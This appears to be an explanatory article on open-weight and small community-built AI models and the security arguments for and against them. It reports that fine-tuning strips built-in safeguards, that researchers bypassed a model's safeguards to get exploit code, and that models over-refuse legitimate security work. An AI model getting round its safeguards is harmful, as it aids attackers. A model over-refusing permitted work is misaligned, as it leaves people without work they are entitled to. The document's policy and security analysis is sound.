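# Open-weight AI models and the security case for small, community-built ones

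## What open-weight, fully open and small models are

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and change because its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and other people use it through a website or a programming interface. Both terms usually refer to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Companies publish the largest open-weight models, but universities, non-profits, public institutes and volunteers also train or adapt models openly.

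People disagree about how openness affects security. Some argue that small models from open projects are safer to depend on than a company's service, because outsiders can examine them and no single firm controls them. Others respond that nobody can take back published weights, that users can remove a model's protections, and that one serious misuse could lead to rules that also hurt harmless projects. Much of the disagreement depends on what a developer has published and how large the model is.

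### Weights, running and fine-tuning

To run a language model, software splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns them into numbers and multiplies these by the model's weights, layer after layer. This produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the numerical parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. People call weights "parameters" when counting them, so an 8B model has eight billion parameters.

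Training sets these numbers, starting from random values. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the developer has a file of trained weights. Running the model means loading that file into memory and doing the multiplications. This requires neither the training data nor contact with the developer. The Swiss canton of Ticino, for example, translates sensitive government documents on an in-house service that uses an open model, according to the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2026).

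Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, usually far fewer than the original training used. The same procedure can teach a model medical vocabulary or make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. A popular shortcut called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. According to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, from the newsletter aicentral, adapting a general model to a specialised task this way takes hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

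### Degrees of openness

Liip, a Swiss digital agency, runs two versions of a chatbot about the city of Zurich, using models at opposite ends of the range from closed to fully open. In July 2026, it moved the main version to GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model from OpenAI. It moved the open-source version to Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model, a day after that model came out. Liip can send questions to Luna for as long as OpenAI offers it, but it can keep its copy of Apertus indefinitely and look up what text the model was trained on.

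Many models fall between these because their developers publish the weights and little else. As of July 2026, the largest is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

| | Closed | Open-weight only | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | GPT-5.6 Luna | Kimi K3 | Apertus 1.5 |
| Weights | Stay with the developer | Public | Public |
| Training data | Withheld | Withheld, or only described | Public |
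| Training code | Withheld | Usually withheld | Public |
| Who can run it | The developer and its partners | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware |

A fully open model is therefore an open-weight model whose developers also publish other parts of their work. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what full openness includes, listing five axes: weights, data, code, recipes and values. "Values" refers to a public charter of the principles that the developers train the model to follow. The European OSAI Index also checks each part of a release separately. For the first Apertus, it found weights from many stages of training and well-documented code, but no peer-reviewed paper yet.

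"Open source" is a looser term than either. Özcan and colleagues avoid it for advanced AI because so many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and that the developer release the weights and all the code for preparing the data, training the model and running it. The developer does not have to release the data itself, but must describe it in enough detail for others to build a substantially similar system. This was the most controversial part of the definition, and the Initiative settled on it because some developers train on sensitive data that they cannot release. A model can therefore be "open-source" in the Initiative's sense without being fully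 open.

### Public weights, public data and small size

A model can have public weights, public training data or a small size without the other two, though people often argue about open models as if the three always came together.

Kimi K3 has public weights, but its training data is not public and it is too large for any laptop. A bank that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on its customers' letters and kept the file on its own server would have a small model with neither public weights nor public data. The oddest case would be a large model with public data but private weights. A company could make one by training a model of several hundred billion parameters on the datasets behind Apertus, which anyone can download, and selling access without publishing the weights. A model can also have two of the three properties. Google's Gemma 4 12B is small and has public weights, but Google has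 not released its training data.

The distinction matters because the security arguments depend on different properties. Someone checking whether a model's training text contained planted material needs the data, because the search is much harder with only the weights. A town hall that wants to keep its files off a company's servers needs downloadable weights and a model small enough to run on its own machines, but not the training data. The objection that nobody can recall a release applies to any model with published weights, whatever its size, though the possible harm depends on what the model can do.

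### How small is small

The most practical measure of a model's size is the memory its weights take up. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Users can round them to fewer bits, which is called quantization, but this loses some precision. The memory in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by eight.

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 TB. That would nearly fill fifteen data-centre graphics processors with 96 GB of memory each, leaving little room for the text the model is working on.

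Real files are somewhat larger than this arithmetic suggests, because some parts of a model work badly when rounded. OnPrem.ai, one of 15 organisations that tested the weights of Apertus 1.5 before its release, found that 8-bit rounding did almost no harm, but that a 4-bit format in the attention layers of the 8B model (the parts that relate each token to the others) produced invalid output. For the 70B model, the workable compromise was 8 bits for attention and 4 bits for the other large blocks of weights. Xu and colleagues report that this version takes 49 GiB (about 53 GB), compared with 132 GB for the unrounded file and 35 GB if every weight took exactly 4 bits. It runs on one 96 GB processor with space for more than 200,000 tokens of text.

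If "small" means a model can run on a laptop or a single data-centre processor, Apertus 8B is clearly small and Apertus 70B barely qualifies after compression.

### How much computing power training takes

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Several laws use it as a threshold for legal duties, so it is worth knowing where the figure comes from. The usual estimate is

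training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on methods for predicting how models improve with scale, explains where the 6 comes from. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calls the formula the standard approximation for dense models, in which every weight is used for every token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only part of their weights for each token. Their compute estimate counts only these active parameters, but all the parameters still need memory.

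Apertus is a good example because its developers publish the token counts. They trained the first generation on 15 trillion tokens and continued the training for version 1.5. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* model card lists the new totals as 19 trillion tokens for the 8B model and 17 trillion for the 70B.

| Model | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
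| Apertus 1.0 70B | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 19 trillion | 9.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

*Apertus* (2025), the developers' technical report, puts the training compute for the first 70B model at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 7% above the rule of thumb. A gap like this is normal because the rule of thumb leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. The training run used around 6 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour) and an estimated 5 GWh of electricity.

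Fine-tuning takes far less compute than the original training. By the formula, fine-tuning an 8B model on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of a hundred books, takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Xu and colleagues measured up to 300 trillion operations per second on each processor while training their 8B model. At that speed, a single processor would finish the fine-tuning in about 27 minutes, while the original training of the first 8B model would take it about 76 years.

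Memory is the tighter limit for a hobbyist, because ordinary training keeps several extra numbers for every weight. A full training checkpoint for Apertus 70B takes about 1.2 TB, nine times the size of the weights alone. LoRA avoids most of that overhead because it keeps extra numbers only for the small set of weights it adds.

### Who builds community models, and who pays

Training a useful model from scratch costs far more than a group of volunteers can usually raise, so the projects that do it rely on public computers or donors.

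The Swiss public sector provides both the staff and the computer for Apertus. ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, lead the project with CSCS, which also supports it with a grant. The computer is Alps, a public research machine whose main partition has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 processors, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). The latest version of Apertus is 1.5, from 24 July 2026. The team has also released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models made partly by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS that Apertus does not aim to compete with the most advanced private models.

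France has paid for similar work through its national supercomputer, Jean Zay. *BLOOM* (2022) describes a 176-billion-parameter multilingual model that took about three and a half months to train on 384 of its graphics processors. BLOOM needs about 352 GB at 16 bits per weight, so a public institution's model can be large. A later French model, Lucie 7B, used 574,564 GPU-hours on Jean Zay's newer processors. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) puts that at roughly 5% of the yearly capacity of that part of the machine. A national research computer can evidently train a model of this size now and then, though every such run takes computing time from other scientists.

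Private money can also fund fully open models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up, builds the OLMo models, now spelled Olmo. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement of November 2025 promised access to every training stage, checkpoint and dataset, for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. VentureBeat reported that Ai2 then gave the 32B reasoning model a longer final stage of training and released the result as Olmo 3.1. In October 2026 Ai2 published Olmo-core 3, training code for large mixture-of-experts models, so its next models may well be bigger.

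EleutherAI started as a group of volunteers in an online chat and later became a non-profit research institute. It has relied heavily on donated computing time. Its Pythia models, from 2023, have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. They are much less capable than current models but are useful for research. EleutherAI published the training data and many intermediate versions of each model so that others could study how abilities and faults develop during training.

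Far more people adapt models than train them from scratch. Özcan and colleagues note that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. Many of these are fine-tuned or compressed versions of models released by companies. Someone who fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen at home and shares the result has made a small, open-weight, community-built model. They can publish every example they added, but they can't show what data Alibaba used to train Qwen.

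An adaptation of a fully open model does not have that gap. Researchers at EPFL used Apertus as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building medical language models. Hack Apertus, a series of hackathons running from October 2026 to May 2027, also invites teams to build on Apertus. Whether outsiders can trace a community-built model's origins therefore depends on its base model.

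### Built-in and provider-side safeguards

Developers can put protections against misuse into the weights or around the model, and publishing the weights affects the two very differently.

A built-in safeguard is part of the weights that users download. Developers create it by training the model on examples of how to respond to harmful requests, which makes it tend to refuse them. For Apertus 1.5, about 16,000 of the 3.7 million examples in the first round of fine-tuning showed refusals, and most of the safety training came in later rounds. This can also make a model refuse harmless requests. On a set of difficult requests that resemble harmful ones, the 8B model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after the first round to 81.5% after the last, although Xu and colleagues point out that some of those requests do deserve a refusal.

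Fine-tuning can also remove a model's built-in safeguards. Xu and colleagues say this is true of Apertus. They therefore assessed its potential for harm using copies that no longer refused harmful requests, and consider the model's limited abilities the main defence against malicious use.

Provider-side safeguards run on the computers of whoever hosts the model. The host can filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and close accounts. Users who can access the model only through the host's service cannot switch these safeguards off, and the host can improve them quickly.

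Closed models normally have both kinds. An open-weight model can have both only when people use it through a host. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes a public chat service for Apertus 1.5 run by an organisation outside the Swiss consortium. That host could add any filter it likes. Someone who runs the same weights on a laptop gets only what is in the file. The official download page asks people to accept a usage policy and share their email address and username, which creates a record of who took the file but puts no technical limit on what they do with it.

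The same model card shows that a developer has little control over copies people have already downloaded. Swiss AI provides no output filter. When people ask it to delete their personal data, it tries to comply by changing its training data filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. It has to advise users to download the new version every six months because it cannot update their copies.

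## The case that small open models are more secure

Supporters of small open models argue that an organisation is safer with a modest model it can examine, supervise and keep than with a more powerful one it can use only through a company's service. No single document contains the whole argument, but four texts from 2026 together cover most of it.

The best known is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that 25 companies and organisations signed on 24 July to discourage US policymakers from restricting open-weight models. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) came out in April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The other two are a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), and a blog post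 by Chris Wright, chief technology officer of the software company Red Hat.

All four defend open models in general. The letter's signatories recommend efficient, specialised models for everyday work, but their reason is to save money. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said when he shared the letter that the world needs "frontier open models" as well as closed ones. The claims that small models are more secure therefore need other support, mainly from the cost of training small models and the views of the Apertus developers.

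### Who signed the letter

Many of the signatories would make money if open models spread. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* points out that Nvidia sells chips to everyone and that Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face build open models. Thousands of companies running their own models would buy more chips than a handful of large providers, according to The State of AI, an industry news site. Microsoft earns money either way because its cloud service sells closed models and hosts open ones.

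Some interests also appear on the list twice. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator led the founding of one signatory, the lobbying group American Innovators Network, in 2025. Both firms also signed separately, as the Chinese business site Huxiu noted in *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026). Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, however, are non-profits.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell the leading closed models, did not sign at first. They would have gained from restrictions on Chinese open-weight competitors. OpenAI signed later, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Microsoft's current list includes Google and EleutherAI, the non-profit that developed the Pythia models, but not Anthropic.

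These interests are a good reason to check the signatories' claims, but they don't make the claims false.

### More people looking for faults

The first security claim from Microsoft and the other signatories is that many independent examiners will find more faults than one company's staff. They say closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while a broad community can study an open-weight model's behaviour, identify its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Brookings adds that only a company's staff see the inner workings of a closed model.

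Researchers can do more with a model's weights than with a closed service, which only lets them send questions and see answers on the provider's terms. With the weights, they can run the model as often as their hardware allows, record its internal activations as it runs, and fine-tune it to see whether a fault goes away. They can also repeat a test a year later on exactly the same model, whereas a company can change the model behind its service.

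OnPrem.ai's discovery that 4-bit rounding could break Apertus 8B is a modest example. But the developers had invited OnPrem.ai to test the model, and most community-built models on Hugging Face are unlikely to get nearly as much attention.

### Single points of failure

Relying on a few closed providers also creates single points of failure, which are parts whose breakdown stops everything that depends on them. The letter's signatories warn of this, and Red Hat makes the same argument about the tools that security teams use.

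Hugging Face divides the work of dealing with a software flaw into four stages, which are detecting it, verifying that it is real, coordinating a response and getting the fix to users. In an open project, different people can handle each stage, and if one group is slow, another can step in. With closed software, all four stages depend on the company. Hugging Face also thinks that keeping code secret protects it less than it used to, because AI systems are getting better at working out what a program does from the version that runs on a machine.

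That argument is about ordinary software and applies only partly to AI models. Open-weight models remove the dependence on one company's servers but not on one company's training, because thousands of adapted models descend from a few families such as Alibaba's Qwen. If a Qwen model has a hidden fault, people who fine-tune it may well pass the fault on without knowing.

### What defenders can get hold of

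Attackers use whatever tools they can find, including models with their protections removed. The signatories conclude that defenders need models with comparable abilities to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Red Hat adds that security teams who can't study open models may not understand the tools attackers use.

Closed models can refuse legitimate security work because searching for a flaw to repair it looks much like searching for a flaw to exploit it. Brookings cites Hugging Face, whose investigators turned to an open-weight model in July 2026 after closed ones refused part of their work. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which describes automated filters for Fable 5, the general-release version of its most capable model, that deliberately block some probably harmless requests. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. Widening it stops more dangerous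 requests but also more legitimate security work.

Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that small and medium-sized companies can rarely rely on having the most advanced US models, because of high costs and changing restrictions. The security experts Axios interviewed said that cheaper models already find plenty of flaws.

This part of the case fits awkwardly with the claim that small models are safe because they can do little harm. If a model is too weak to help an attacker find a flaw, it is probably also too weak to help a defender find it first. Hugging Face partly answers this by saying that a model's ability in cybersecurity doesn't rise smoothly with its size. A small model inside a system designed by security specialists might match a much larger one at lower cost. But skilled attackers can build such systems too. The argument holds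 only if defenders gain more than attackers do, and Hugging Face gives reasons to hope for this but no measurements.

### Keeping data and access

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its documents to anyone else. Hugging Face recommends this for organisations with sensitive data, which can also fine-tune the model on internal records behind their own firewall. The canton of Ticino's translation service works this way.

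Closed providers have a security reason to keep customers' data. Anthropic required 30-day data retention for Fable 5 so that it could study attempts to get round the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It admitted that this did real harm to its relations with customers. Such monitoring makes misuse easier to catch, but a hospital or ministry may not be able to accept it.

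Running a model locally also means taking over the provider's security work. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert, who heads the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, said that businesses are responsible for securing the system around a model, whichever type they choose. A town hall with one overworked technician could easily protect its files worse than a large cloud company would.

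The other advantage of a local copy is that no provider can switch it off. In June 2026, customers of Anthropic's two newest models lost access because they had no local copies of the models.

### The Mythos 5 interruption

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

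Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says it then tested several less capable models and found that they could do the same. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it also reports that government researchers judged its safeguards very strong.

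Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*, operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, after users had been without it for 19 days.

Foreign customers had the most reason to worry. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian report, quotes the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that the interruption had affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty. That question remained partly open after the controls ended. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that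 Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future model releases.

This is strong evidence that depending on a provider is risky. The customers had done nothing wrong, and the users of Mythos 5 were defenders whom a security policy ought to protect. Customers could not have relied on switching to a competitor's newest model, because OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. An organisation running Apertus on its own server would not have been affected.

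It would not have had anything like Mythos 5, though. Customers who lost the new models could also fall back on Anthropic's older ones, which were probably still more capable than any model that runs on a laptop. The episode is therefore a good argument for keeping a local model as a backup for work that must not stop, but weaker evidence for using a small open model instead of a closed one. Governments can also forbid organisations to use an open-weight model, so a bank could have a working copy that it can no longer legally run.

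### Supervising agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to take actions, such as running commands or editing files. Hugging Face advises against giving agents almost complete autonomy because people could lose control of them. It prefers semi-autonomous agents, which need human approval for certain steps and can take only actions that people have specified in advance.

Suppose a company wants an agent to look for flaws in its software. It could let the agent read the code and propose repairs, but not change the code or access the internet. A separate program would check every action against a list of permitted ones, and an engineer would approve each repair. The company would also log everything the agent did, so that someone could reconstruct a mistake.

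Hugging Face argues that this works much better with open components, since human approval means little if people can't see what they are approving. But most of these controls are in the software around the model. Red Hat similarly describes an agent as a complete stack of software, and counts the harness (the program that connects the model to its tools) and the sandbox (the closed-off space in which it runs) as ordinary engineering. A company could put a closed model inside the same sandbox, with the same list of permitted actions.

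Public weights still help a little. An organisation that runs the model itself can record every word it generates, including intermediate reasoning that a provider might withhold. It can also be sure that the model it tested last month is the one running today. But it cannot tell from the weights why an agent chose one action over another.

### Less harm and cheaper repairs

The developers of Apertus treat their model's limited abilities as the main defence against malicious use. This is the closest any of the four texts comes to arguing that small models are safer because they can do less. That claim may be the most important in the case, because if a model can't give much help with an attack, it matters less that users can remove its refusals or that nobody can recall it.

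However, a model's size does not determine its ability. Since the Pythia models came out in 2023, better training data and distillation have let developers fit more ability into the same amount of memory. A small model released today may be harmless, but the next one of the same size still needs testing.

Small models also take less computing time to repair. If someone finds planted material in a model's training data, the most thorough fix is to remove it and retrain the model from scratch. At the top speed the Apertus team measured, 1,000 processors would take about four weeks to repeat the training of the 8B model and about eight months for the 70B one. A university with time on a national supercomputer could consider retraining the 8B model, though not as a routine repair.

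Running a set of test questions on an 8B model costs roughly a ninth as much in computing as running it on a 70B model, so more groups can afford to repeat one another's tests. The saving is smaller for tests that need a biologist or a security specialist to judge the answers, because their time costs the same whatever the size of the model.

### Which claims depend on which property

These arguments rely on different combinations of public weights, public training data and small size.

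| Claim | Public weights | Public training data | Small size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent examiners find more faults | Needed to study the model's internals | Needed to search for planted text | Helps, because more people can run it |
| A few closed providers are single points of failure | Needed | Not needed | Helps, because more organisations can host it |
| Defenders need the abilities that attackers have | Needed where providers refuse or restrict access | Not needed | May work against the claim |
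| A model run in-house protects data and cannot be withdrawn | Needed, unless the organisation trains its own | Not needed | Needed by anyone without large servers |
| People can supervise agents with limited powers and readable logs | Helpful, not essential | Not needed | Not needed |
| Small models can do less harm | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Small models cost less to test and retrain | Needed for outside tests of the internals | Needed for outsiders to retrain from scratch | Needed |

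Nothing in the table depends directly on who trained the model. A small open-weight model from a large company, such as Google's Gemma 4 12B, has most of these advantages, but its training data is not public. Fully open projects such as Apertus and Olmo do publish theirs, which is the main security reason to prefer a community-built model.

### The precedent of open-source software

The letter's signatories base much of their case on history. In the 1980s many people expected good software to come only from companies that kept tight control of their code. Open-source software now runs most of the internet, and the signatories say it showed that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. Red Hat, whose business grew out of the Linux operating system, expects open AI models to win over doubters in the same way.

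The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) makes the weaker claim that open-source software is "no more or less risky than other software", in guidance for government agencies quoted by CyberScoop. The difference, in CISA's view, is that agencies can check the code themselves instead of relying on a vendor's assurances. Whether the software is safer then depends on whether anyone checks it.

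Heartbleed, a flaw in the open-source library OpenSSL, is the standard example of nobody checking public code well enough. A large share of the world's websites used OpenSSL to encrypt their traffic. The program failed to check the length of a certain kind of message, which let an attacker read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, including passwords and encryption keys. The faulty code was public for about two years before researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the flaw in 2014. OpenSSL had only a handful of developers, and most of its users assumed that someone else had checked the code.

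Public review did better in 2024 with the backdoor in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had added code that let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected machines. The first compromised version came out in late February. About five weeks later, the developer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on his Debian Linux systems were using too much processing power, and he traced the cause to xz. He published his findings on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024).

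Reading the public code would probably not have revealed the backdoor. Most of the malicious material was in compressed files disguised as test data, and one part was only in the packaged release that people downloaded. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) noted that someone looking at the public repository would have seen nothing wrong. Freund found the backdoor because the program behaved strangely and he could then trace the problem to its source.

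Both cases are also limited as evidence, because no one knows how many similar flaws remain undiscovered in closed software. They do suggest that public code helps most when a capable person has a reason to investigate it. Popular projects attract such people more often than small ones do. The xz case shows that an attacker can get into an open project by posing as a helper, and community-built models share this risk if they accept training data or code from strangers.

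### Why weights are different from code

When Freund suspected xz, he could look for the instructions that caused the delay. Someone who sees an open-weight model behave strangely can't do this, because the model's weights are billions of numbers. This is Huxiu's main objection to the letter's use of history. It says that people can use and modify weights but can't read them like source code, and that the signatories' argument is really that open models are secure because people can test them.

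The letter's wording supports that reading, since the signatories speak of examining models' "behavior". Lichtenberg's summary of the same claim, that more researchers could "audit code", blurs the difference between testing a model and inspecting its code. Testing is valuable, and researchers with the weights can do more of it than customers can. But tests cover only the situations someone thought to try, so they can easily miss a backdoor with an unusual trigger.

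Publishing the training data and code closes part of the gap. Jack Cable and Aeva Black, then at CISA, supported open models in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source* (2024). They also warned that users would struggle to understand models and fix their weaknesses unless developers disclosed the training data, as The Stack reported in *CISA backs open source AI, plays down security concerns*. By 2026, CISA was advising organisations to treat a model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance if they lacked enough information about its data and training, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). On that advice, a model like Kimi K3 gets stricter checks than ordinary open-source software, even though anyone can download it.

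Even a fully open model is harder to check than a program. A programmer can often rebuild a tool like xz from its source code in minutes and compare the result with the published file. Rebuilding Apertus 8B would take those four weeks on 1,000 processors, and the new weights would probably not match the old ones exactly, because tiny differences in the order of calculations add up during training. An auditor would then have to decide whether a mismatch came from tampering or normal variation.

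Gilbert told Cybernews that people can fix the weaknesses they can see in open models. He was answering Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, who had said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Fixes to models are also harder to spread than fixes to open-source software. Many software users are slow to install updates, but the fix is often a few lines that anyone can add to a modified version of the program. Someone who has fine-tuned a faulty model usually has to download the corrected weights, repeat the fine-tuning and test the result again. People who don't know about the fault, or who like the old version because it refuses less, will keep it.

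A closed provider can change its service for everyone at once. Before restoring Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that, by the company's own measurements, blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. Every user got the filter, whether they wanted it or not, and with it more mistaken refusals during routine programming.

The letter's signatories accept that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that a ban would be the wrong response. The strength of that argument depends on the model. An old copy of Apertus 8B that no longer refuses anything is a tolerable problem if the model could never do much harm. A similar copy of a model with abilities close to those of Mythos 5 would not be tolerable, and the signatories want capable open models as well as small ones.

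## The case for testing capable models before release

If nobody can recall a model's weights after release, its developer has to find out beforehand whether releasing them is safe. For models that might help with serious attacks, some researchers and companies want developers to test them before release.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out this position in a post on 27 July 2026, three days after Microsoft and the other signatories published their letter. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business.

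Amodei opposes a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, and says that stopping US businesses from using models with such abilities would do nothing about misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment is whether a model reliably does what its developers intend). He also welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models entirely, such as those from start-ups and universities. His position would therefore allow most small community-built models.

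Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for war or repression. He thinks publishing model weights makes no difference to that danger. To address it, he proposes limits on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation of American models, rather than testing.

### Why an open release is a different decision

The most detailed guidance on such decisions comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM open-weight models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back.

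A developer who holds back a harmless model for three months can therefore still release it, but one who publishes a dangerous model can't end the harm by withdrawing it. This is a good reason to accept some delay when the danger is serious and uncertain, but not to wait indefinitely, because people go without the model's benefits while it is held back.

A bad test result is also more serious for a model without provider-side safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards when they released new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The developer of an open-weight model with the same result could not rely on provider-side safeguards, which do not apply to downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues conclude that an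 open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

Tse and colleagues also describe who might misuse a release, from ordinary users who run whatever they find to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. A skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and share the result, so ordinary users don't need the skill to do it themselves. The researchers therefore want developers to judge a model by the most harmful version a well-resourced outsider could make from it. Methods for making safeguards harder to remove might eventually change this, but developers can't yet rely on them.

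Hardware still limits who can use the largest models. Few people can run Kimi K3 at home, even if someone has removed its safeguards. This complicates the claim that small models are safer, because a small model would be easier to misuse than a large one with the same dangerous ability.

The acceptable level of risk also depends on how well society can absorb the harm. Tse and colleagues weigh this against what the model can do, who might misuse it and in what settings. For example, a model that was too risky to release one year could become acceptable the next if screening of DNA orders improved. They recommend an overall judgement rather than a formula, so two careful developers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

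### Where attack may be faster than defence

Amodei agrees with Microsoft and the other signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He rejects their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

His example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could cause a pandemic, using widely available materials. He argues that defending against it would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. The first vaccines were ready within a year, but producing enough for most of the world took much longer. Giving the attacker and the defender the same model would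 not make them equal, because the defender would still need factories, trials and millions of willing patients.

This differs from most software attacks, where a defender who finds the flaw first can often fix it within days. A general rule that openness favours defence, or that it favours attack, would probably be wrong for one of the two fields.

Özcan and colleagues compared two American assessments in mid-2025, one from the National Academies of Sciences and one from the research organisation RAND. Both concluded that AI systems could not yet fully automate the creation of a biological weapon, and that the work still required substantial expertise. RAND was much more worried about what future models might do, because it had looked at general language models and found them quickly approaching expert level. The National Academies had focused on specialised tools for designing proteins and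 other biological material.

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive proof can leave people exposed to severe harm. Amodei proposes testing each capable model, so that neither side's assumptions decide the matter in advance. This is the strongest part of his case because it holds even if he is wrong about biology.

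### Releasing in stages

People outside the company could still use a model that fails a test. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, with developers opening a model further as they show that doing so is safe. Most models could stay fully open. For a highly capable model with clear scientific value, the developer could give the weights only to researchers whose identity and security it has checked, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a closed environment without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

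Tse and colleagues sort models into three risk zones. A model is in the green zone if its risk would be broadly acceptable even with its safeguards removed. Its developer can then publish the weights with normal documentation. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or only to approved users. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If later evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the only option left is to limit the damage in other ways, such as asking websites to stop hosting it.

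Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. It first let security partners it had vetted examine the model, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account is the company's own, but the example shows that a commercial developer can delay an open release without abandoning it.

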